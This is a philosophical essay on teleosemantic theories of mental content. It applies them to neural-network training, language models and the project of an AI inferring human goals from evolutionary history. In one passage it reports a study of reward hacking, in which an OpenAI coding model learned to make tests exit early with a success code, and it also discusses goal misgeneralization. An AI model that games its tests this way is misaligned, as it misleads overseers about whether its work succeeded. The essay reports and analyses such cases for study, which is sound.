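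Shea holds that a swamp system has no functions, and so no contents, at the instant of its creation. He argues that this is the right result for the simple systems he discusses, because representation explains why a system succeeds or fails, and a new swamp system has not yet succeeded or failed at anything. It acquires functions piece by piece as it interacts with its surroundings. If climbing onto the bank keeps Swampman alive, his states might soon represent the bank, but his "molybdenum" state might not acquire content for years.

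Dretske could say something similar, since he thought learning could recruit an internal state within a creature's lifetime. Millikan would find this harder to say, because she denies that Swampman has any organs for forming concepts or correcting beliefs.

Shea's view leaves a smaller problem. Swampman's first step towards the bank looks just like his later ones and gets him out of the water just as well. Richmond suggests sending him to the laboratory before he has learned anything. If the scientists' explanations work equally well then, it is unclear why his states should lack content until he has learned something.

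### History or structure

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), had written about teleosemantics in 2023 and returned to it in a blog post about Swampman. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), Demski starts from the idea that a thing means what it has been optimized to reflect. He had said that he was comfortable counting Swampman's thoughts as meaningful. A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had optimized them. Demski replied that "optimized" can mean two things:

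- A thing is *historically optimized* if some process, such as natural selection or a person's work, made it the way it is.
- A thing is *structurally optimized* if its structure reflects optimization, whatever its origin. We identify this by finding that we can predict the thing well by supposing that it is optimized for some purpose.

If meaning requires historical optimization, Swampman's thoughts mean nothing at first. But Demski suggests that his brain would quickly improve them as he looked around and considered his situation, so they would soon acquire meaning. This is close to Shea's view. If structural optimization is enough, Swampman's thoughts have meaning from the start, because we can predict a great deal about him by supposing that they are organized to match the world.

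The structural option seems to have the odd consequence that a patch of gas can mean that one plus one is two. There is so much gas in the universe, and its particles pass through so many arrangements, that somewhere they will briefly form the symbols "1+1=2". Demski leans towards thinking that this arrangement counts as optimized, even though the best way to predict a gas is to assume that its particles move at random. If we consider only that patch at that moment, the supposition that it carries a true message fits it very well.

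Diacoumis proposed requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, whether or not they had evolved. This would exclude the gas, which has neither, but not Swampman, who has both. Diacoumis conceded that without a history there might be several candidates for the consumer, and therefore for the content.

Dennett's intentional stance would exclude the gas for a different reason. It requires a system to be predictable across a wide range of cases, and the symbols disappear at once, while Swampman goes on avoiding puddles and answering questions. But relying on this requirement shows that structural optimization is a form of interpretation, in which a thought's meaning depends on which assumption about its purpose gives the best predictions. Diacoumis had already objected that this was the intentional stance and no longer teleosemantics.

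Demski regards the choice as open and says the structural option keeps the insight he cares about. But that option also limits what can determine Davidson's desires. Suppose Davidson always steps around puddles, and we could predict this equally well by assuming that he wants dry feet or that he wants clean shoes. The past effects of his desire might settle which he wants on the historical view, but they can't on the structural view, because Swampman has the same structure without that past and the two must want the same things.

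## Learning and training as sources of function, from neural selection to language models

Evolutionary history can determine very little about whether Davidson steps around puddles to keep his feet dry or his shoes clean. His ancestors had no shoes for most of human history, and they shared most of their evolved traits with other people's ancestors. If Davidson cares about clean shoes and his neighbour cares about dry feet, the difference probably comes from something in their own lives.

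### What the history of a population leaves out

Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, develops a more general objection to relying on evolution. Natural selection is a process in populations, so it explains why a type of trait became common, but not how the trait develops or works in one individual. In 1990 Lickliter and Berry introduced the term "phylogeny fallacy" for the mistake of answering a question about a trait's development or mechanism by saying how it evolved. For example, saying that newborns' startle reflex to loud noises is innate does not explain how their nervous systems come to produce it.

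Rama argues that teleosemantics has a similar problem with error, because a mistake happens to one individual at one time. Suppose someone who has always recognised the plant on her balcony takes a drug and mistakes the plant for something else. Her evolutionary history hasn't changed, so it can't explain why she is wrong today when she was right yesterday. Selection alone also can't explain which things have representations, since human hands evolved through selection but represent nothing.

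The case of the drug seems to combine two questions: why the woman went wrong, which the drug explains, and what makes this a case of going wrong, which her history is supposed to explain. Similarly, dust in the works may explain why a clock is slow, but we need a standard of correct time to call it slow. Rama's point about hands is sound, but Millikan doesn't claim that selection alone makes something a representation, since she also requires a producer, a consumer and a mapping rule.

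Rama lists three facts that a theory relying on evolution alone couldn't explain: members of one species can represent different things, people acquire concepts such as WIFI far faster than natural selection works, and what someone can represent depends on experience. Dretske's recruitment and Millikan's derived functions both address this problem. But derived functions depend on evolved mechanisms, and recruitment needs a state that was a perfect indicator while the animal was learning. Other philosophers have tried to treat learning as a source of functions in its own right.

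### Synapses that outlast their rivals

Garson widens the definition of function. He argues that a trait can get a function by lasting longer than its rivals, even if it leaves no copies. On his account, a function of a trait is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention within a population.

His main examples are nerve connections. At birth, several nerve cells connect to each fibre in a mammal's muscles. Over the following weeks, these connections compete until one is left on each fibre. Those that drive the fibre more strongly tend to survive. The surviving connection has no offspring, but it outlasted the others partly because of what it did.

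If similar competition takes place in the brain, it could give functions to parts of a single person's nervous system. Suppose a synapse in your brain survived because it helped you to recognise your grandmother, while others disappeared. Its function would then be to help you recognise her, even though nobody else has a synapse with that function and no ancestor of yours benefited from one.

Garson needs the words "within a population" to keep the definition from covering too much. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves isn't the function of their hardness. Garson says the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's chances. This may not exclude every case, since a hard rock could shelter a soft one behind it. The requirement may also exclude too much, because a lot of learning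 strengthens or weakens a connection without removing any competitor. It would be strange if only learning that eliminates something could create functions.

### Shea's task functions

Shea doesn't require competition. He asks why a system still tends to produce a certain outcome, and he allows several kinds of answer. An outcome is what he calls a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

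- **It is robust.** The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- **Something has stabilised it.** The system produces the outcome because doing so led to natural selection in its favour, helped the system itself to persist, or brought feedback from which the system learned. (For artefacts, Shea also allows deliberate design.)

A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so that outcome is robust, but no past benefit explains why the ball rolls there. A polar bear's white fur hides the bear, and selection has stabilised this effect, but the effect isn't robust because the fur doesn't adjust to anything to produce it. The man who can't let go of an electrified pole satisfied Wright's definition of function, but his case fails the robustness condition for the same reason.

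Shea illustrates the idea with a toy machine that moves along a line and can recharge at a point T. Suppose T is 7 metres from the left-hand end (an invented figure). A register, *r*, changes as the wheels turn, so it normally matches the machine's position. The machine subtracts *r* from 7, then moves right if the result is positive, moves left if it is negative and stops if it is zero.

| True position at the start | Reading of *r* | 7 − *r* | What the machine does | Where it stops |
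|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | 5 | Moves 5 m right | 7 m, at the charger |
| 10 m | 10 | −3 | Moves 3 m left | 7 m, at the charger |
| 2 m, after a wheel has slipped | 4 | 3 | Moves 3 m right | 5 m, short of the charger |

Once such a machine has recharged at T, reaching T is one of its task functions, even if the machine came together by accident. It is still running, and still disposed to go to T, because going there kept it running.

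On Shea's account, a component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The reading *r* correlates with both the machine's position and how far its wheels have turned, but the machine gets to the charger because *r* matches its *position*. So *r* represents position, and misrepresents it in the last row of the table. Unlike Dretske's indication, the correlation doesn't have to be perfect, and the relevant history may be as short as one visit to the charger.

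This answers Rama's worry better than evolution alone can, because the function and the mechanism belong to the same individual. It also makes contents easy to acquire, so someone who thinks representation requires more than a register and a subtraction will want a further condition. Shea's theory is also only about fairly simple states, not beliefs and desires.

### Optimised to reflect

In 2023, Demski proposed the still more general idea that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. This covers stocktaking sheets as well as brain states. Such a sheet is about the goods on the shelves because a clerk adjusted its figures to match them.

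If the handwriting on the sheet gets worse towards the bottom, you can infer that the clerk was tired, but this isn't part of what the sheet means, because nobody optimised the handwriting to show it. Demski thought the usual Bayesian picture, in which a message matters for how it changes probabilities, had no good way to separate a message's literal meaning from everything else one can infer from it. He admitted that optimisation is complicated in practice, since people choose their words partly to tell a simple, coherent story and not only to make each statement accurate.

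Later that year, in "Meaning & Agency", he connected this idea with endorsement. You endorse a forecaster's opinion about rain if you would adopt her probability as your own on learning it:

- your probability of rain, given that hers is *p*, equals *p*.

You can endorse a chess program in a related way. You don't know which moves it will make, but you expect them to give a better chance of winning than moves you could have chosen. Roughly, seeing something as optimised for a purpose means trusting it over your own calculations for that purpose.

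Endorsement seems more useful for recognising optimisation than for fixing content. A professional meteorologist may have no reason to adopt an amateur's probabilities, but the amateur's forecasts are still about rain. If they were about rain only for people who knew less than the amateur, content would depend on who was judging, and teleosemantics is meant to avoid that dependence. The 2023 formula avoids it only if there is a fact about what a process has optimised a symbol to reflect. Trained neural networks are a good place to look for such facts because engineers can record every step of their training.

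### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, are adjustable. To train one, engineers usually define a loss, a number that is higher the further the network's output is from the output they want. A program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent:

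- new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single connection, of weight *w*, from a lamp detector to an output. When the lamp is lit, the output equals *w*, and the engineers want it to be 1. If the loss is (1 − *w*)², its slope is −2(1 − *w*). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step raises *w* by a fifth of the gap between *w* and 1. A weight that starts at 0.10 reaches 0.28 after one step and 0.90 after ten. The rat's chance of pressing the bar when it saw the lamp rose through the same values.

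The rat had to press the bar before food could reinforce pressing it, whereas a network's training algorithm can calculate that a larger weight would be better without trying it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), treat training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss, which they call a crucial disanalogy.

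This difference may not matter for functions. Even if mutations had tended to be useful, hearts would still be for pumping blood, provided they spread because they pumped it. Functions depend on whether a thing's effects help to explain why it is still there. The first increase in *w* doesn't pass this test, since it happened because of what a larger weight *would* do. But each later step depends on the output that the current weight produces. If the increase had made the output worse, the next step would have reversed it. So the weight is 0.90 at the end of training partly because of the outputs it produced during training.

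Gradient descent therefore works differently from natural selection. The example has no competing variants, and Garson's definition doesn't clearly apply to it. Gradient descent is much closer to Shea's learning with feedback, and that seems enough to give a network functions.

It does not make those functions determinate. Suppose the lamp always hums when it is lit, and the network also has a hum detector. If both connections start at the same strength, they have the same slope at every step and grow together. Unlike the thumping of a heart, the hum helps to produce the right output, so a complete record of the network's history would still include both the light and the hum, as with the frog.

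### Why reward may give a network goals

A system can have the function of lowering the loss without having a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Butlin argues that only some kinds of training produce systems with goals. In supervised learning, engineers supply the right output for each input, such as the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, its action affects what it encounters next, and it receives rewards along the way.

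Butlin grants that both kinds of system meet Dretske's conditions for agency, since both learn to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to. For example, a system at a fork in a corridor might earn 1 point for turning left, which ends the game. Turning right earns nothing at once but leads to a room where the next move earns 10. If the system discounts a reward one step later by a tenth, turning right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so training will strengthen the right turn because of where it leads. A photograph classifier can't learn in this way, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

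So Butlin concludes that the system in the corridor can act in order to reach the room, while the classifier only gives better answers to one input after another. This fits how Dretske and Papineau explain desire, since past results keep the behaviour going.

Engineers could record the trained system's moves and use supervised learning to make a second network copy them. The copy would turn right at every fork, but no reward would ever have followed its own turns, so on this view it would have no goal of reaching the room. A teleosemanticist who is willing to deny that Swampman has thoughts can accept this too, but it is harder to accept about two machines that might stand side by side in a laboratory and that their engineers could easily mix up.

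Even where reward does produce a goal, it can be hard to say which one. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to play a video game in which it was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. Like the kimu on their hill, it had benefited from one thing during training by heading for another. A theory like Millikan's suggests that the system was after the coin and made a mistake, because only the coin brought reward. But in the new levels it behaved more as if it was after the right-hand wall.

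### Two conditions for a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, starts out with no goals of this kind. In the first stage, called pre-training, engineers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave the one that actually came next. The model then continues through the original text regardless of what it predicted. Because its predictions don't affect what it encounters, it resembles the photograph classifier by Butlin's standard.

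It might still have states that are about the world, or it might be in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this comparison in 1990 to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem. Each entry leads to more symbols, and none leads to a cat. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same question about the lists of numbers, or vectors, with which language models work. They argue that a model's internal state can be about something outside language, whatever its users read into it, if

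1. the state carries information about that thing through a causal connection; and
2. a history of selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Language models are causally connected to the world through people. People write about what they see and do, so the world helps shape the patterns in their writing. Many of our own connections to things are also indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain.

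To meet the other condition, they rely mainly on the training that follows pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a question, and people rank them by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the model. If an honest answer must be true, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. Those states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts, and they misrepresent when the facts are otherwise. A model that often gives false answers can still have states with such content, just as a beaver's splash can mean danger even when most splashes are false alarms.

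More tentatively, they argue that pre-training may be enough in some domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves from written records of Othello games. It was never given the rules or shown a board, yet Li and colleagues found internal states that encoded which squares held which pieces. When Nanda and colleagues altered these states so that they encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

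The experiment shows that the model has these states and uses them. But a record of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, so predicting legal moves well requires getting the board right. Ordinary text does not tie prediction to truth in this way. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. When the model has to complete such a sentence, it lowers its loss by predicting "Moon" rather than a true completion. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that games are a special case.

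Their argument implies, surprisingly, that neither images nor a body automatically gives a model states about the world. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, is a poor candidate for having such states, because success in training depended only on which captions went with which images. Attaching a finished language model to a robot does not provide them either, unless further training makes the model's states depend on how the robot's actions turn out.

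### Statistics, beliefs or the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the same theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning, the training that follows, redirects them towards what people *believe*, as expressed in texts and raters' judgements. The paper adds that a system may not need states about the world to understand things.

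Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how representations connect to things in the world, but denies that the two have answered it. Cojocariu argues that training selects for suitable language, and that any connection with the world belongs to the human raters, with the model having it only through them.

The Great Wall example shows why the critics have a point. Raters will reward an answer that repeats the myth if they believe it, and mark it down if they know better. Whenever the raters' beliefs differ from the truth, training favors answers that match their beliefs. By Sober's test, then, training selected for agreement with the raters, and truth mattered only as far as it affected what they believed.

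A comparison with children weakens this conclusion. When a child calls a fox a cat, a parent may correct her, and the correction depends on what the parent believes. Yet we don't conclude that the child's concept CAT is about whatever her parents take to be cats. The truth usually helps explain the correction too, since parents tend to believe that something is a cat because it is one. Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), draws a related distinction between pre-training, which favours probable continuations, and human feedback, which selects against inappropriate answers *because* they are inappropriate. On this account, feedback can give a model the task of producing true answers.

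However, the child also tries to stroke the fox, and finds out that her parent was right. CAT helps her succeed only if it matches actual cats. A chatbot that has learned only from ratings doesn't put what it learned to any similar use that could correct its raters' mistakes. So the critics may well be right about such a model, at least on a theory like Millikan's.

### When no one rates the answer

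Many recent models have also learned from rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming problems, a computer ran the model's code and checked whether it passed a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for setting out its answer in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's success rate on questions from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

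This procedure resembles selection more closely than the lamp example does. The model produces a group of different answers to the same question, partly at random. Suppose it writes sixteen and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. Because an answer's advantage depends on the other answers' scores, the procedure even involves something like the competition that Garson requires.

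The critics' premise doesn't hold for this training. If a piece of code crashed when the computer ran it, the model would get no reward, even if every programmer believed the code worked. The mathematics problems are a less clear case, because people supplied the answers, and if one of those answers was wrong, training would reward the model for giving it.

In April 2025 OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train its model o3 to use tools, including web search and running code. When a model runs a program and receives the result before its next step, its output affects its later input, as in Butlin's corridor. Training can then favour a search or a trial run because of what it leads to. Such training meets Butlin's condition for having goals much better than training to predict the next token does.

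In a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to robots. They point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the positions of the robot's own parts and records of its actions. They argue that at least some of the internal states in such models persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result. They also ask whether the content in systems that combine a language model with memory and tools belongs to the model, the whole system or some part of it.

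An accident in training suggests that content in these systems need not derive from the engineers' purposes, the way a fuel gauge's content does, even though the engineers chose the rewards. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was being trained to write programs. The engineers wanted programs that worked, but the model began making the process stop early, with an exit code that counted as success, before all the tests had run. Training strengthened this trick because it earned the reward.

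The engineers certainly did not mean the model to exit early, so if the trick acquired a function, it did so through the history of rewards and not through their intentions. The case also limits what the evidence can show, because passing the tests and writing a working program usually went together, and both belong to the history. When the model passed the tests without writing a working program, it was still rewarded. Taking human opinion out of the training does not guarantee that the model's states are about what people cared about. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such systems may be partly alien and may not match human concepts at all.

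### Words that already have a meaning

Running code and moving robot arms may give a model states about programs and objects within reach, but they do little to explain how its sentences about cats could have meaning. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod says it is hard to find functions that involve the world in a task like predicting missing words. But this matters only if the words a model produces have to get their meaning from its internal states. Words already have meanings in a public language, and Grindrod argues that a model can use them meaningfully by taking part in that language.

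He applies several theories, including Millikan's own account of words, on which "cat", like "quark", gets its meaning from its history of use. When a language model writes "cat", it produces another copy of the word because of how people have used it, and readers respond in the usual way. So the word can be about cats even if nothing inside the model is. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the view that a name refers to something because of the history that connects the two. They argue that the history of the texts a model learned from may be enough for its words to refer, even if the model has no access to that history.

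In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object that words have literal meaning only when someone produces them with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. They deny that a model can simply defer to how other people use a word. Whether this is a problem for Grindrod depends on one's theory of language. On Millikan's theory, a word's history is enough to give it its meaning, and the speaker doesn't need a further intention.

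But this route gives the word "cat" only derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from generations of people who already had thoughts about cats. A model could therefore produce a true sentence about a cat even if the states behind the sentence represented only which words tend to follow which.

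## Whether an AI could recover human goals from evolutionary and learning history

A language model may well be right when it says that a man steps around puddles to keep his shoes clean. But an AI that is supposed to help people has to identify such goals reliably, including for people who have never explained themselves. One suggestion is that it could infer their goals from how humans evolved and what each person has learned.

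### History as what makes a goal, and as evidence of it

Two claims could lie behind this suggestion:

- **History makes a goal what it is.** A desire is for one outcome and not another partly because of what selection or learning favoured it for.
- **History is evidence about goals.** Facts about how a desire arose make some answers about its object more probable than others.

Teleosemantics holds that history determines what a desire aims at, but someone who rejects that can still accept that history is evidence of what it aims at. A doctor who learns that a patient smoked for thirty years has good evidence of lung damage, although the damage consists entirely in the current state of the patient's lungs. Dennett could likewise treat a creature's past as a shortcut to the interpretation that best predicts its behavior. Even if history does determine what a desire aims at, that history may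 have left no trace to use as evidence.

Papineau's woman at the fridge shows how the claims differ in practice. Suppose an AI knows that the states that send people to fridges mostly exist because they got people fed. Before watching her, it puts the odds that she wants food, and not cold air on her face, at 19 to 1. It then adjusts the odds to what it sees:

- new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if she wants food ÷ probability of the behaviour if she wants cold air)

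She stands in the draught for a minute and takes nothing. If the probability of this is 0.02 for someone who wants food and 0.5 for someone who wants cold air, the odds that she wants food are now 19 × 0.04, or 0.76 to 1. The probability has fallen from 95 per cent to 43 per cent.

If history is only evidence of what she wanted, enough behaviour of this kind can outweigh it. On Papineau's theory, the history of the mental state that moved her to act determines what she wanted. Her standing in the draught is then at most evidence that a different state moved her, or that she changed her mind.

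None of the researchers discussed below reports a working system built on either claim. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known method for inferring goals, a program observes what someone does and looks for goals that would make those actions sensible, much as Davidson's interpreter would. Online shops do use data about their customers' pasts, but mainly as a sample of their choices, not as a record of how they came to have their desires.

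In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a related project for AI systems themselves, "thought logging", in which one program would list another's beliefs and goals as they change. He counts the other program's history among the facts the logging program could use. He says that no broad and reliable technique for this exists yet, and that for humans we have only piecemeal methods based largely on behaviour.

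### Four steps from a history to a goal

An inference from someone's history to her goal could go like this:

1. Identify a motivational mechanism, something in the brain that drives a person towards a certain kind of outcome in varied circumstances.
2. Find out what kept mechanisms of this type in the lineage, by tracing what they did for the ancestors who had them.
3. Add what reinforced the mechanism's promptings in this person's own life.
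4. Choose a description of the goal from among those that fit the record.

| Step | What an AI would need | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brain recordings, and experiments that stimulate or disable parts of the brain | Most experiments of the second kind on healthy people, which would be unethical |
| 2 | The variants that competed, what each one did, and how many descendants their bearers left | Most of the losing variants, and nearly all of the behaviour |
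| 3 | What the person did, what followed, and what state she was in at the time | Nearly everything from early childhood, and most of her internal states since |
| 4 | A rule for choosing a description | Agreement about the rule |

Much is lost at the second step, but not everything. Fossil teeth carry traces of diet, and researchers can compare living species. Cats, for example, have a broken copy of a gene for the sweet receptor and show no interest in sugar. This suggests that a taste for sweetness lasts in lineages that eat plants but can disappear in those that eat only meat.

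At the third step, an AI might have years of someone's shopping records. These would show that she bought a cake every Friday, but not whether she enjoyed it, ate it out of habit or gave it to a neighbour.

No amount of data would complete the fourth step, because even a full history can fit several descriptions of what something is for, as the example of the frog and its flies showed. Chalmers argues more generally that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a state its content. If we had one, we could apply it to a full description of the system. Until then, an AI that followed these steps would have to choose among rival theories, which can assign different contents to something as simple as a taste for sugar.

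### A taste for sweetness

Sweetness is among the easiest cases of human motivation for the first step. Sugar binds to a receptor on the tongue, which sends signals to brain circuits involved in reward. Burke and Small (2015) report that newborn mammals, including humans, respond positively to a sweet taste without prior experience of it, although experience before and after birth may modify the response. So there seems to be an inborn mechanism that draws people to sweet food. We can call the state it produces "the craving", because "the craving *for sweetness*" would assume an answer to the fourth step.

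The table compares two imaginary sisters, only one of whom has the craving, to show what the second step could establish. It covers a single season, and all its figures are invented.

| Food | Difference the craving makes to portions eaten | Energy per portion, after the effort of finding it | Effect on the sister with the craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet and nourishing, such as ripe figs | 80 more | 50 kcal | +4,000 kcal |
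| Sweet only, such as a berry with hardly any sugar | 20 more | −5 kcal | −100 kcal |
| Nourishing only, such as nuts | 10 fewer | 50 kcal | −500 kcal |

(A few African plants bear something like sweet-only berries, fruit that tastes sweet because of a protein.) The sister with the craving ends the season 3,400 kcal ahead. If the extra energy helps her raise more children and they inherit the craving, the craving will spread.

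The whole gain came from the figs, which were both sweet and nourishing. The berries were a small loss, so sweetness without energy didn't help. But the craving also led her past the nuts, so it wasn't responding to energy as such. We now know everything about this history that could matter, and the main theories still give different answers about what the craving is for:

| Theory | What the craving is for | Would a diet drink satisfy it? | Would nuts? |
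|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Nourishment, because providing it is what kept such cravings in existence | No | Yes |
| Papineau | Something sweet, because that is the result it makes people pursue whether or not they expect anything further | Yes | No |
| Dretske | Whatever the craving makes reinforcing | Yes, if the taste is enough to reinforce drinking it | Only if their energy is also reinforcing |
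| Neander | No answer, since her theory is about perception | – | – |

These theories also allow other answers. A follower of Millikan might prefer *nourishment from something sweet*, since the craving never helped anyone get nourishment from nuts. Neander's theory does apply to the taste itself, but in more than one way. The taste of a diet drink misrepresents the drink if the receptor's function is to respond to sugar, but is accurate if its function is to respond to any substance that fits it.

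Artificial sweeteners make it easy to get sweetness without energy, which our ancestors rarely could. People keep buying diet drinks, so the craving for sweetness can evidently guide behaviour even when it brings no energy. Many choose these drinks *because* they contain no energy, which fits Papineau's test very well. Millikan can answer that a diet drink sets off the craving without supplying what the craving is for, just as a lead pellet sets off a frog's snapping without feeding it. We can therefore learn a good deal from sweeteners about how the mechanism works, but they don't refute a theory on which mechanisms often fail to achieve their function.

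The disagreement affects which drink an AI assistant would bring a woman on a diet who asks for "something sweet". If the AI used Millikan's rule to decide what she really wanted, it would bring her the sugar she was trying to avoid. Millikan doesn't recommend this, and could say that the request also expresses other desires, including one to lose weight. But the AI would then need to identify those desires and decide which should prevail, and the history of the craving does not help with that.

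### Mice that could not taste sugar

Sweeteners provide taste without energy. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied the reverse, energy without taste, in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*. They tested whether mice that could not taste sweetness, because they lacked the gene *trpm5*, would still come to prefer sugar water.

According to Scitizen's news report on the experiment, *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008), the researchers first confirmed that the altered mice were indifferent to the taste of sucrose (table sugar). They then let each mouse drink for 30 minutes a day, alternating daily between sugar water from a spout on one side of the cage and plain water from a spout on the other.

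Over several days the mice came to prefer the sugar spout. In a final test both spouts supplied plain water, and the mice drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been. They had no sweet taste to guide them, so they must have learned which side to choose from something that happened after they swallowed.

The researchers repeated the procedure with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. Normal mice drank it eagerly, while the altered mice largely ignored it and never developed a preference. The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and learning, in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain's reward system:

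| | Sucrose | Sucralose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mice | Dopamine rose | Dopamine rose |
| Mice unable to taste sweetness | Dopamine rose | No detectable rise |

Sugar appears to reinforce drinking in two ways, through its taste and through its effects inside the body. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a later experiment on the second. In two control groups of mice unable to taste sweetness, the preference for the side where sucrose had been was 70 and 79 per cent. In similar mice that also lacked a certain class of brain cell, it was 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, though the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold for only one of the two control groups. When the experimenters artificially activated these cells while normal mice drank sucralose, the mice preferred it to sucrose,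 reversing their usual choice.

On Dretske's definition, a normal thirsty mouse seems to want both a sweet taste and whatever sugar does inside the body. The definition doesn't settle whether this is one desire that either outcome would satisfy or two desires that sugar water satisfies together. It also implies that when an experimenter has switched on a mouse's cells, the mouse wants sucralose more than sugar, which is at least a fair description of what it does.

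The results also complicate Millikan's answer. If a separate mechanism detects sugar in the body, the taste mechanism may have a narrower job, such as picking out promising food before the animal has digested any. When a sweet berry contains no energy, we could then say that the taste mechanism did its job, even though the other mechanism detected no sugar. But if we treat the two mechanisms as parts of a single feeding system, *nourishment* again looks like the best description of what the system is for. How an AI divided up the brain in the first step would therefore affect which goals it found in the fourth.

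The second route may detect glucose rather than energy in general. *Dietary sugars*, a review, cites an experiment in which mice without the gene had access to two bottles for 24 hours at a time. They learned to prefer glucose to water but did not learn to prefer fructose, which supplies about as much energy. Ripe fruit usually contains both sugars, so ancestral mice would rarely have had one without the other. The history of their meals therefore fits both answers to *energy or glucose?*, just as it fit both answers to *sweetness or energy?*

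### What alignment researchers have made of evolution

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used sugar to make much the same point as Papineau makes with chocolate. People carry out adaptations that spread genes in the past, which is different from aiming to spread them.

Yudkowsky separates four things that the word "purpose" tends to run together. A screwdriver's *cause* is the plan in its designer's mind, and its *shape* is how it is built. Its *consequence* might be a cut hand. Its *meaning* depends on the user, and could differ between a carpenter and a murderer. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. For a taste bud, the cause is a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and reproduced. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that reinforce behaviour. The consequence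 today can be obesity and fewer children, the opposite of what the sensor used to bring about. Yudkowsky leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to "you and your moral philosophy".

This is a good warning against jumping from the second step to the fourth. Teleosemanticists would dispute that meaning comes only from a user. But for an AI that has to predict what someone will do, the mechanism's current structure matters most, and history is mainly useful for guessing at the parts we can't observe. The mouse experiments show why guessing is difficult. The sensor on the tongue turned out to be only one of the sensors connected to those circuits.

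Sarma and Hay (2016) explicitly suggest in *Mammalian Value Systems* that an AI should use evolution as evidence. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI begins with a rough, uncertain idea of what people value and improves it by watching them. With a better starting idea, the AI would need fewer examples and so would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. Sarma and Hay base this starting idea on affective neuroscience, the study of the brain mechanisms of emotion. Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven had identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

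Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They suggest that some conflicts might disappear at the level of mammalian values. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, perhaps the first really wants spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit them both.

The proposal would help with some questions more than others. One of Sarma and Hay's examples is a household robot that cooks the family's pet because it is nutritious. A robot that began with the idea that mammals form attachments would have a reason to check whether the family loved the animal. But it would still have to find out *which* animals they loved, and as Sarma and Hay admit, that can be hard to tell on a farm. It depends on the particular family's customs and memories, and knowing the seven systems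 common to all mammals would help very little in working those out. The restaurant example has the same limitation, because a liking for noodles is not one of the seven systems.

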